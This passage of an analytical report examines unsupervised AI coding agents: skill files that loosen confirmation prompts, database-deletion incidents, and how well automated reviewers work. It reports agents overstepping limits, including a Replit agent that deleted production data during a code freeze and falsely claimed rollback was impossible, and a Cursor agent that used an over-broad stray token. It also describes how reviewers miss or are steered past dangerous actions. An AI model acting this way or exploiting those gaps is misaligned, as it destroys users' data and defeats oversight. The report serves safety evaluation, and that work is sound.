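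The headline figure includes more than instructions not to ask the user. The largest group of loosening lines, 33.9%, told the agent to use options that turn off other programs' confirmation questions, such as a package installer asking for a "yes" before it proceeds. Another 27.4% told the agent to skip confirmation, and 16.0% told it to keep going where it would otherwise stop. On a separate test set, the detector found 61% of the loosening lines, and about 30% of the lines it flagged were not loosening. Sanko and Tian think their count of affected skills is probably too low.

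A skill can change how readily the model stops on its own and can steer the agent towards commands that avoid a safeguard, but it cannot switch off a prompt that the agent program enforces. This influence matters most in bypass mode, where the model's decision to stop and ask is one of the few checks left. Skills that run shell code, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening line, even when Sanko and Tian compared skills with the same amount of language about oversight.

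Among families of near-identical skills that contain lines loosening oversight, 2.4% accounted for half of all copies. Of the edited versions, 93.4% kept the original's instructions on oversight. A few authors therefore decide for many users whether an agent should check in. The study counts published files, not use, so it doesn't show how many agents have acted on these lines. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has much control over a text file that a customer copies from GitHub.

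### Careless users or a different kind of supervision

Anthropic's February study gives a more favorable account of people who turn off the prompts. As users gained experience, they used automatic approval more, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

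Several findings support this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent as it works, and about half said they limit it in advance. Four fifths were more willing to grant permission when the agent ran in an isolated environment. Most work done without step-by-step approval is also brief. Anthropic put the median turn at around 45 seconds, and even at the peak in early January, only about one in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes. Switching off the prompts and watching the agent for 45 seconds is quite different from going to bed while it runs, as Imoto did.

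Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions, using a model to rate how well each user understood the task. The agent typically took five actions per instruction from a novice and twelve per instruction from an expert. Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success, such as code that passes its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. So the users who delegate most at a time often understand the task best. The study did not look at approvals, so it only indirectly supports the claim that experienced users supervise well.

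The interruption rate is weaker evidence than it seems that experienced users swap one form of supervision for another. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". That understates a near doubling, but even at 9%, more than nine in ten turns run without interruption. The two trends are also separate averages over all users at each experience level, so the people who interrupt may not be the people who auto-approve.

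The rise from 20% to over 40% may also partly reflect which users stayed rather than what they learned from experience. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in mid-February, so a user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who used an agent that much may have been readier than most to trust it from the beginning.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a harmful action isn't among the five most common reasons. Users are mostly watching for bad or slow work, which is a different kind of supervision from the kind a confirmation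 prompt provides.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an outside, public dataset of real sessions with coding agents, gives a similar impression. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%, much less often than Anthropic had reported. Users corrected the agent more often after a turn than during it, and they did so even in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent writes all the code.

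Correcting an agent's mistake afterward is good enough only if the action can be undone. A user can fix a bad edit to a version-controlled file the next morning, but cannot recover deleted data that was never backed up. A user who plans to intervene has very little time to stop such a deletion. The one at PocketOS took seconds, and the one in TechRadar's account took less than two minutes.

Anthropic had Claude assess a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through its API. Claude judged that only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible, that 80% came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. It saw only fragments of the traffic, and some of the actions may have been tests. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, so people supervise agents less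 on tasks where errors are harder to foresee.

The charitable reading therefore holds for most of the work that experienced users hand over, but not for the small part where a prompt would have been most useful. It also doesn't fit everyone. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 40.2% said they sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring, and one interviewee described his method as crossing his fingers. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

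Both of Anthropic's studies measure Claude Code only in interactive sessions, so they leave out the runs that worry people most. These include scheduled scripts and overnight loops, which have no user present to interrupt them. According to the June study, the non-interactive use it leaves out is a substantial share of activity.

### Three deleted databases

The best-known accidents with customers' agents involve production databases, the live ones a business runs on. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) summarises three such accidents.

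In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr, Jason Lemkin, was building an application with the agent on Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. He had declared a code freeze, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, records that he had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The agent deleted the production database anyway. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent was still able to delete the database.

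*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who acknowledged that an agent "in development" had deleted production data. His account describes a fault in the platform's design more than in any user's choice of mode. An agent building a new version of an application shouldn't be able to reach the database that the application's customers depend on. Replit supplied both the agent program and the hosting, so it could fix this. Summaries of the case name Replit's agent but not the model behind it.

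The second accident happened at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. A coding agent was moving the site's infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages. Using an out-of-date state file, the agent ran the command that destroys everything on the list. This deleted the production database on Amazon's cloud, along with its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff found another snapshot, and the data was restored a day later. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, took responsibility in the title of his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

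A confirmation prompt might have helped here, but only a well-informed user would have known to refuse. Destroying temporary resources is a normal part of such a migration. The danger was that the state file was out of date, and the text of the command would not have shown this.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cursor, carried out the PocketOS deletion. This is the clearest case for testing closed providers because Anthropic supplied only the model. The agent was working in staging, a trial copy of the system, when its credentials failed to match. It then used a stray token that had far broader permissions than the task needed.

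Railway, the host, recovered the data from its own backups and then changed its API to delay deletions. The delay protects customers whatever agent program they use and however they set its permissions, and it would work equally well against an agent running on an open-weight model. Anthropic's confirmation prompts do not apply in Cursor, so Anthropic could influence the agent only through the model's training and whatever checks ran on Anthropic's servers, and neither prevented the deletion.

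*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* concludes that in all three cases the agent's instructions did not stop it, and the data survived because of a layer the agent could not reach. In each case a platform or host restored the data. The summaries mention no confirmation prompt that the user could have refused, so it is unclear whether a stricter permission mode would have changed the outcome. Anthropic has had similar near misses, and its March post mentions an internal agent that attempted migrations against a production database.

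Three accidents cannot show how common such losses are. Anthropic has tried to get closer to a rate by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review. The model looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved the actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cannot be applied to ordinary sessions, because the sample included only sessions that already looked suspicious, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The users in the two groups may also have been doing different work. Still, the results show that serious accidents happen with the prompts switched on.

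Public catalogues have the opposite bias, because they depend on somebody reporting a loss. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approvals because the prompts slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents each issued a command to delete a table from a production system. Each table was a scratch copy that the developer had just made and meant to rebuild. The organisation reviewed the commands, found them authorised and harmless, and recorded no incident. The same settings and credentials would have let an agent delete any other table, but the team would not appear in a public catalogue until that happened.

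## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer an automated reviewer as a substitute for the confirmation prompts that many users turn off. The reviewer makes agents safer only if it misses fewer dangerous actions than the user did and the user doesn't then give agents so much more work that the gain disappears.

### How Claude Code's auto mode judges an action

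Anthropic uses an example from its own incident log to show what auto mode should block. A user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in the project's version history. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and proposes a command to delete them.

Claude Code first compares the command with the user's own rules. A deny rule stops it, and a narrow allow rule lets it run without further review. Next, it allows actions that only read files, and most edits to files inside the project. Anthropic lets those edits through because users can inspect them in version control and a review would delay every change to the code. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. That includes most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

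The reviewer starts with a fast filter that gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise the same model reads the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

In Anthropic's March figures, the slower check reduced false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, and adding the slower check cut these false alarms to 0.4%. Of the dangerous actions from real sessions, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%, because the slower check also cleared some actions that the filter had rightly flagged. Anthropic could have used the filter alone, but with so many false alarms, many users would presumably have gone back to bypass mode.

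The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's instruction file. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. This leaves the reviewer with less context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that number in a list or invented it.

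Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of information. When it was also given the agent's explanations and command results, it did worse on the dangerous cases. When it had only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous cases but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. A separate check scans whatever the agent reads for planted instructions and warns the agent about them, without blocking anything.

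According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the reviewer's hard rules, chiefly the one against sending data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says in the conversation. The user can override softer rules by writing an exception or asking for the exact action. For example, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. Likewise, a request to clean up old branches doesn't authorise a bulk deletion on the server, since the user may have meant only the local copies.

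When an action is blocked, Claude Code gives the agent a reason and the agent looks for a safer route. The user is notified and can approve the action for another try. If blocks pile up, an interactive session goes back to asking the user, but a script has no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended the script's run in that case. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. An agent running in an overnight script can therefore keep proposing variations on a blocked action, and the reviewer could mistakenly approve one of them.

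### How Codex's Auto-review differs

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer handles only requests to leave the sandbox, such as commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review. The branch deletion would reach the reviewer because it needs the network, but a command that emptied the project's source folder would not.

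Auto-review changes only who answers Codex's approval requests. The sandbox's limits stay the same, and if the user has set Codex never to ask for approval, there are no requests to review.

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. It reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, its tool calls and their results, and the exact request. It can look things up to fill gaps, though it rarely does. OpenAI gives its reviewer much of the material that Anthropic withholds. The reviewer can check where a job number came from, but it may also read text that an attacker planted.

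When the reviewer refuses a request, Codex tells the agent why and instructs it not to pursue the same result by another route. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer also examines the retry and can refuse it again.

Codex relies less on its reviewer than Claude Code does, because its sandbox still confines every unreviewed action. In Claude Code, the reviewer is the main barrier between a shell command and the rest of the machine, unless the user has turned on the separate sandbox.

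### What the companies measured

Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 went to the reviewer. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative. It shows how rarely the reviewer interferes, but not whether its decisions were right. They tested that on invented cases, where the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also refused 99.3% of actions that followed planted instructions to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data. The second rate fell to 90.2% when the tests included planted instructions to delete or tamper with data, although the researchers thought most of the extra misses were not serious. They did not publish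 the number of cases.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions that an employee had refused at the time or that someone had flagged afterwards. The reviewer missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a reviewer to spot too. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, the miss rate was 5.7%.

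In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

These figures don't show which company has the better reviewer, because OpenAI's 90.3% comes from invented cases and Anthropic's 17% from real ones. Both figures are also for older systems. Claude Code now uses a newer model as its reviewer by default, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer.

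Some of Anthropic's evidence for auto mode is weaker than it looks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a blocked action, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 ordinary actions would have a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. False alarms alone could therefore produce the Gusto figure, even if the reviewer never stopped anything dangerous.

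### Paid testers against the reviewer

Anthropic compared people with the automated reviewer on the same commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. They worked in an environment built for the test. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

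The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not fall with session length.

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having them review commands after the automated check would have added almost nothing. But they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, such as someone working on their own company's database. The code wasn't theirs, they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted, and they were there to finish a task.

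However, customers also approve nearly all of their prompts, so the testers may have behaved much as customers normally do. The choice of commands may also have favoured the reviewer. Clearly dangerous commands should be the easiest for a model that judges text, whereas the 52 real cases were hard because the user had partly asked for the action. The vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in an announcement making auto mode the default.

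Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions has the advantage of using real work. Serious harm that the user had not asked for was less common in auto mode than under manual approval (2.4% versus 6.3%), and the gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

But auto mode was still optional when these sessions took place, so its users had chosen it and may have been more careful to begin with. Anthropic gave no figure for bypass mode.

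Anthropic also commissioned tests from two outside companies. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed. Trajectory Labs tested agents with planted instructions to leak data or commit fraud. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while a small share succeeded against an OpenAI model running with Auto-review.

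The Trajectory Labs result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to attack. Attacks on Anthropic's models almost never succeeded in bypass mode either, so the reviewer had few successful attacks left to stop. Willison, who has long warned about planted instructions, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Tests that Anthropic did not commission

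Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable amount of damage was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

This is partly because some of these actions never reached the reviewer. Over a third were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without review. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

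Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Most requests are probably clearer. But incautious users seem especially likely to type a vague instruction and walk away, so the 81% may matter more for them than for the average customer.

A reviewer that judges commands by their text can't see what a script will do, and neither can a person reading an approval prompt. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. A file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command removes only temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

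Wu and colleagues ran 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the harm rate fell from 19.7% to 14.8%. This suggests that this kind of reviewer prevents about a quarter of the harm in ordinary risky tasks and less when the danger is hidden in a script.

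The tests covered the design of auto mode, not the product Anthropic sells. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the reviewer was an OpenAI model. The runs without approval also used different agent software, which could account for some of the difference in results. The tests left out Auto-review because Codex's default sandbox lets an agent change files in the workspace without review, so most of the harms tested would never have reached the reviewer.

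Their alternative runs each command in a disposable copy of the environment, shows the reviewer what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer objects. Inside Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewer model, it cut harm on the hidden-tool tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. The researchers were testing their own system, so the results may be biased in its favor, and undoing changes cannot retrieve data already sent off the machine. Still, the size of the difference suggests that the reviewer's main weakness was missing information.

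Imoto's rogue add-on shows the same weakness. A reviewer could judge the installation command, but not what the add-on would do once running. Auto mode would have had a better chance of stopping the access key leak, because its default rules block uploads of secrets to public repositories.

### When the reviewer hands the decision back

The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex can block an action themselves. A reviewer could instead approve the safe actions and pass the doubtful ones to the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this design, along with approval of every action and rules written in advance. The 113 participants had no software background. Seven of the 18 actions in their simulated day went beyond the assigned task.

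| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, passing doubtful actions to the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules the participant wrote in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged all seven overreaching actions in a small test. Participants then approved 46% of them. With the automated check, participants saw eight fewer prompts each but were no better protected than when they approved every action themselves.

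Nothing real was at stake in the experiment, and everyone in the automated group got the same decisions, which the researcher had generated beforehand. It still suggests that a reviewer protects an inattentive user better by blocking than by asking. Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions, but after repeated blocks it goes back to asking the user, whom it was meant to relieve of these decisions.

### How much more work would cancel the gain

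The number of dangerous actions that get through is the number of actions, times the share that are dangerous, times the miss rate. If that share stays the same, a user who moves from manual approval to auto mode lets through as many dangerous actions as before when the number of actions grows by the ratio of the manual miss rate to the auto-mode miss rate.

In the tester experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, a ratio of about 7.8. With auto mode, someone as inattentive as the testers could therefore let agents do nearly eight times as much before the same number of dangerous actions got through. Using the 17% miss rate on real cases, the factor drops to about 5. The table adds the figures from the independent studies.

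| Reviewer's miss rate | Against the paid testers, who missed 86.4% | Against people who approved each action in the simulated day, who missed 40.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 11.0% (planted commands) | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| 17% (52 real cases) | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 81.0% (ambiguous requests) | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Only the 7.8 figure compares people and a reviewer on the same commands. The other figures combine different tests and are rough. A factor below one means the user would be worse off even with no extra work.

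A few users could reach these limits. Someone who supervises one agent for an eight-hour day gets eight agent-hours of work. Two agents running around the clock would provide 48, or six times as much, which is already past the break-even point at the 17% miss rate. Three would provide 72, or nine times as much. Most people will not go that far. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but that figure measures finished work, not how many actions ran unwatched.

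The calculation also assumes that unattended work is no more dangerous per action than supervised work. People may keep agents away from live systems when they aren't watching, which would reduce the danger. But they may also give an unattended agent longer and vaguer tasks, and the reviewer did worst on vague requests. Retries also add risk. If each of three variations on a blocked action had an independent 11% chance of approval, at least one would pass about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the chances aren't independent and both companies tell the agent not to work around a block. In OpenAI's own use, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals.

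Auto mode should reduce risk for people already in bypass mode, since they had no reviewer and many already ran agents for as long as they liked. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions and "arguably a regression" for those who review each action carefully. The effect is hardest to judge for people who disliked the prompts but stayed at their desks because of them, since auto mode lets them leave.

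### Limits the companies admit, and changes users can make

Both companies acknowledge that their reviewers have limits. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also say Auto-review would not protect against a model that deliberately hid its intentions, because such a model could word a harmful request innocently or do damage inside the sandbox.

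Users can also weaken the reviewers. In Claude Code, a narrow allow rule can let a destructive variation of a permitted command run without review, although a setting sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer. Broad rules cause the same problem in Codex, where OpenAI warns that they "often erase the very boundary" that Auto-review should guard. Codex users can write their own review policy unless their employer has set one.

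Claude Code users can replace the reviewer's built-in rules with their own lists. If they write a new list of soft rules without the entry that keeps the defaults, they lose the built-in blocks on force-pushes and production deployments. Leaving that entry out of a new list of hard rules removes the block on sending data to outsiders. Claude Code does not read these lists from a project's settings files, so a stranger's code can't loosen the reviewer, but users can loosen it in their personal settings.

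## What usage policies say about unsupervised agents

Anthropic and OpenAI let private customers turn off both the prompts and the reviewer. Either company's terms could still forbid leaving an agent unwatched on a live system, but neither company has a general rule against it. Their usage policies mostly restrict what customers use a model for. The few clauses on supervision apply mainly to particular fields, such as medicine and lending, or to machines that could injure someone.

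### Rules on purpose and rules on manner

A rule about purpose forbids an aim, such as writing malware, tracking people without their consent or committing fraud. A rule about manner governs how the customer works, whatever the aim. It might require a person to review the output, make the customer tell people that AI was involved, or limit how much runs automatically. Imoto only wanted his side project finished, which no provider forbids, so a provider that wanted to prevent his overnight run would have needed a rule about manner.

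Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits input to its models, including Claude Code subscribers and companies that reach Claude through another firm's cloud. The current version took effect on 12 November, the date Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reported when Anthropic announced it. The policy groups the uses it prohibits for everyone under fifteen headings, including weapons, election interference, surveillance and fraud. Nearly all the rules under these headings restrict the purposes Claude may be used for.

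Anthropic's main rules on how its AI may be used are in a separate part of the policy and cover what it calls high-risk recommendations, in eleven areas that include law, medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or becomes the basis of a decision. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI produced it. Anthropic exempts internal drafts, business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific person, and a few decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim.

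These requirements apply to more customers than they did a year ago. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited them to output shown to consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, so a company that ranks job applicants with Claude for its own use must have a qualified person review the ranking.

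Anthropic also added rules this autumn for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone, such as a conveyor belt or a vehicle on a public road. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and its limits on speed, force or temperature must work independently of the model.

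Anthropic's closest equivalent to a rule against unsupervised agents applies only to machinery. It requires independent limits that, like a sandbox, hold regardless of what the model does. The rule covers an agent that runs a conveyor belt, but not one that can delete a company's customer records.

Anthropic has two short rules for software agents in general. Consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with outsiders must disclose that they are AI. Customers are responsible for making sure the agents they build or deploy follow the policy, including in what they do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, gives twenty examples of agent conduct that the policy forbids, such as flooding emergency services with spam or installing malware. None of the examples requires users to watch or contain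 their agents.

That is a little surprising, because autonomy was one of the reasons for the revision. According to Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026), Anthropic wanted clearer examples of how its rules apply to Claude's autonomous tasks. Teknofilo's *Anthropic prohíbe tratar con crueldad a Claude* (2026) adds that, according to the company, Claude now works longer and more independently than it did a year ago.

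### OpenAI's oversight clause

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include critical infrastructure, employment, credit, insurance, medicine and migration. An action counts as high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests.

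According to a summary by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the previous version covered high-stakes decisions. The new wording adds transactions, submissions "and other steps". OpenAI describes this in its changelog as a clarification, but the new wording suits agents better, because an agent can file a form or move money without making a decision about anyone.

OpenAI's broadest rule on how people use agents is in a separate document, its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. These terms cover "dots", the company's name for agents that act on a user's behalf, and "related agentic features". Users are responsible for "providing oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes giving clear instructions, setting appropriate limits, and reviewing what the agent does and whom it writes to. ConductAtlas describes these duties as new. They apply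 to private subscribers as well as businesses, because OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals include the service terms.

It is unclear whether the duties cover Codex. OpenAI doesn't define "related agentic features", and the section of the service terms headed "Codex and Code Generation" deals only with third-party licences that may apply to the code. If Codex counts, a user who leaves it working overnight could still argue that reading the results in the morning is appropriate oversight for a side project, though that argument would be weaker for his employer's payroll.

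The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) quotes OpenAI's individual terms as also forbidding customers to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", and reads this as a ban on bulk extraction by script. The rule is unlikely to forbid unattended agents, because the same post describes OpenAI promoting Codex for scheduled jobs that run with nobody present.

OpenAI used to control how people used its models much more directly, as with the GPT-3 customers in Shevlane's example. According to the changelog, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, provided they followed its policies. Two weeks later it dropped the requirement to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring to catch breaches. OpenAI now requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct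 access to its models, but not for running an agent unattended.

### Google's older policy

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024, before Google released Gemini CLI or Antigravity. Its four categories are dangerous activities, security, content restrictions and misinformation, according to Swipe Insight's *Google Updates Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy with Clearer Guidelines* (2024). In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google described the rewrite as a simplification that introduced no new policies, and gave phishing and malware as examples of what the policy forbids. A policy arranged by purpose and type of content is unlikely to include a rule on how closely to watch a coding agent.

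Google's terms for particular products have also limited how customers may use them. The September 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025), since replaced, barred customers from using preview products for "commercial or production purposes" without written permission. Such a rule would keep an agent built on a preview model out of a live system whether or not it was supervised, because the rule depends on how finished the product is.

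The EU's AI Act, like the providers' lists, classifies systems by what they are for. Most of its obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which are those that belong to certain regulated products or that their provider intends for one of eight listed fields, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent editing code on a laptop would normally not be high-risk, however much freedom it has. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

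### Three cases

In the first case, a programmer gives an agent full access to his own laptop and leaves it running. This breaks none of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic forbids customers to bypass its guardrails without authorisation, but it provides bypass mode itself and asks the user to accept responsibility for it. OpenAI also provides full access, and its ban on destroying property covers "another's system or property", so it wouldn't apply if the agent wiped the programmer's own disk. OpenAI's oversight clause might apply, if it covers Codex. None of Google's four categories covers this case.

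Letting an agent deploy new software to an online shop's production system overnight, with nobody checking the release, breaks no rule at Anthropic or OpenAI. If the company is instead a lender and the release changes who can get a loan, OpenAI's ban on automating high-stakes actions plausibly applies, because the deployment affects access to credit.

Anthropic's rules would probably not cover the lender's deployment of the agent. If the new software used Claude to approve or refuse loans, a qualified person would have to review those recommendations, but nobody would have to review the code the agent released. The rules on physical actions would cover the deployment only if the agent controlled equipment that could injure people, for instance in a chemical plant.

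Whether an agent may send messages to strangers depends mostly on what it sends and how much. Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit spam, but neither policy defines it. Both also forbid deception, and Anthropic specifically mentions bots that claim to be human. Google forbids phishing and fraud. A few honest letters that mention the use of AI should be acceptable to all three, even if no person read them first. A thousand unsolicited advertisements would breach Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules even if an employee had approved each one.

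Anthropic's disclosure rule doesn't fit unsolicited email well, because it requires a notice at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface, and such an email has neither a chat session nor a product interface. OpenAI's service terms come closer to requiring supervision, because they make anyone who uses a dot to write to strangers responsible for reviewing its communications.

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
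|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the user's own laptop | No breach | No breach of the usage policies; the oversight clause may apply | Fits none of the four categories |
| Overnight deployment to a production system | No breach for ordinary business software; extra rules where an agent controls dangerous equipment | Breach if the deployment has serious effects on people in a sensitive area and nobody reviews it | The 2025 cloud terms barred preview products from production without permission |
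| Messages to strangers | Breach if they are spam or deceptive; AI disclosure for consumer-facing agents | Breach if they are spam or deceptive; users must review what a dot sends | Breach if they are phishing or fraud |

### How far the broad clauses could stretch

Reading the policies this closely may make them look weaker than they are. Providers write broad clauses so they can act on cases they didn't foresee, and some of the wording could apply to careless users.

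OpenAI's ban on destroying someone else's system or property doesn't mention intent. If a freelancer's agent accidentally erased a client's database, OpenAI could treat that as a breach. The freelancer could reasonably reply that the ban covers only deliberate harm, because the policy lists things that people may not use the service "for", and the examples attached to the ban are malicious cyber activity and infringement of intellectual property.

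Anthropic's clause on responsibility for agents is a firmer basis. If an agent can't log in to a service, it might use another company's access token that it finds in an old file. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised access, and its help page gives almost the same example, an agent that uses another person's stored credentials. The user never asked for this but was responsible for ensuring that the agent's actions complied, so on this reading carelessness is enough for a breach. The same help page forbids agents to take actions that "could compromise" critical infrastructure, so a dangerous action is a breach even when nothing goes wrong.

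This clause would be harder to apply to the PocketOS deletion, because PocketOS damaged its own database through its own host, and the policy mainly protects other people's systems.

The bans on circumventing safeguards also do little to restrict unsupervised agents. Turning off the prompts with a documented option doesn't circumvent anything, because the product was designed to allow it. An add-on that clicked "approve" on every Claude Code prompt would be closer to a breach, since Anthropic forbids interfering with restrictions "established within our products", but few people would need one when bypass mode does the same thing with Anthropic's consent. OpenAI could hardly object to someone removing a check from their own copy of Codex, since its source code is public.

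OpenAI also requires API customers to follow its documentation when using the API. That could make some of its safety advice binding, although a warning that something is "not recommended" is a weak basis for closing an account.

These clauses mostly apply once an agent has intruded on someone else's property or entered a protected field, and then only if the provider finds out. An agent that runs unsupervised on its owner's projects for a hundred nights without doing either breaks none of these clauses.

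### Who answers for the damage

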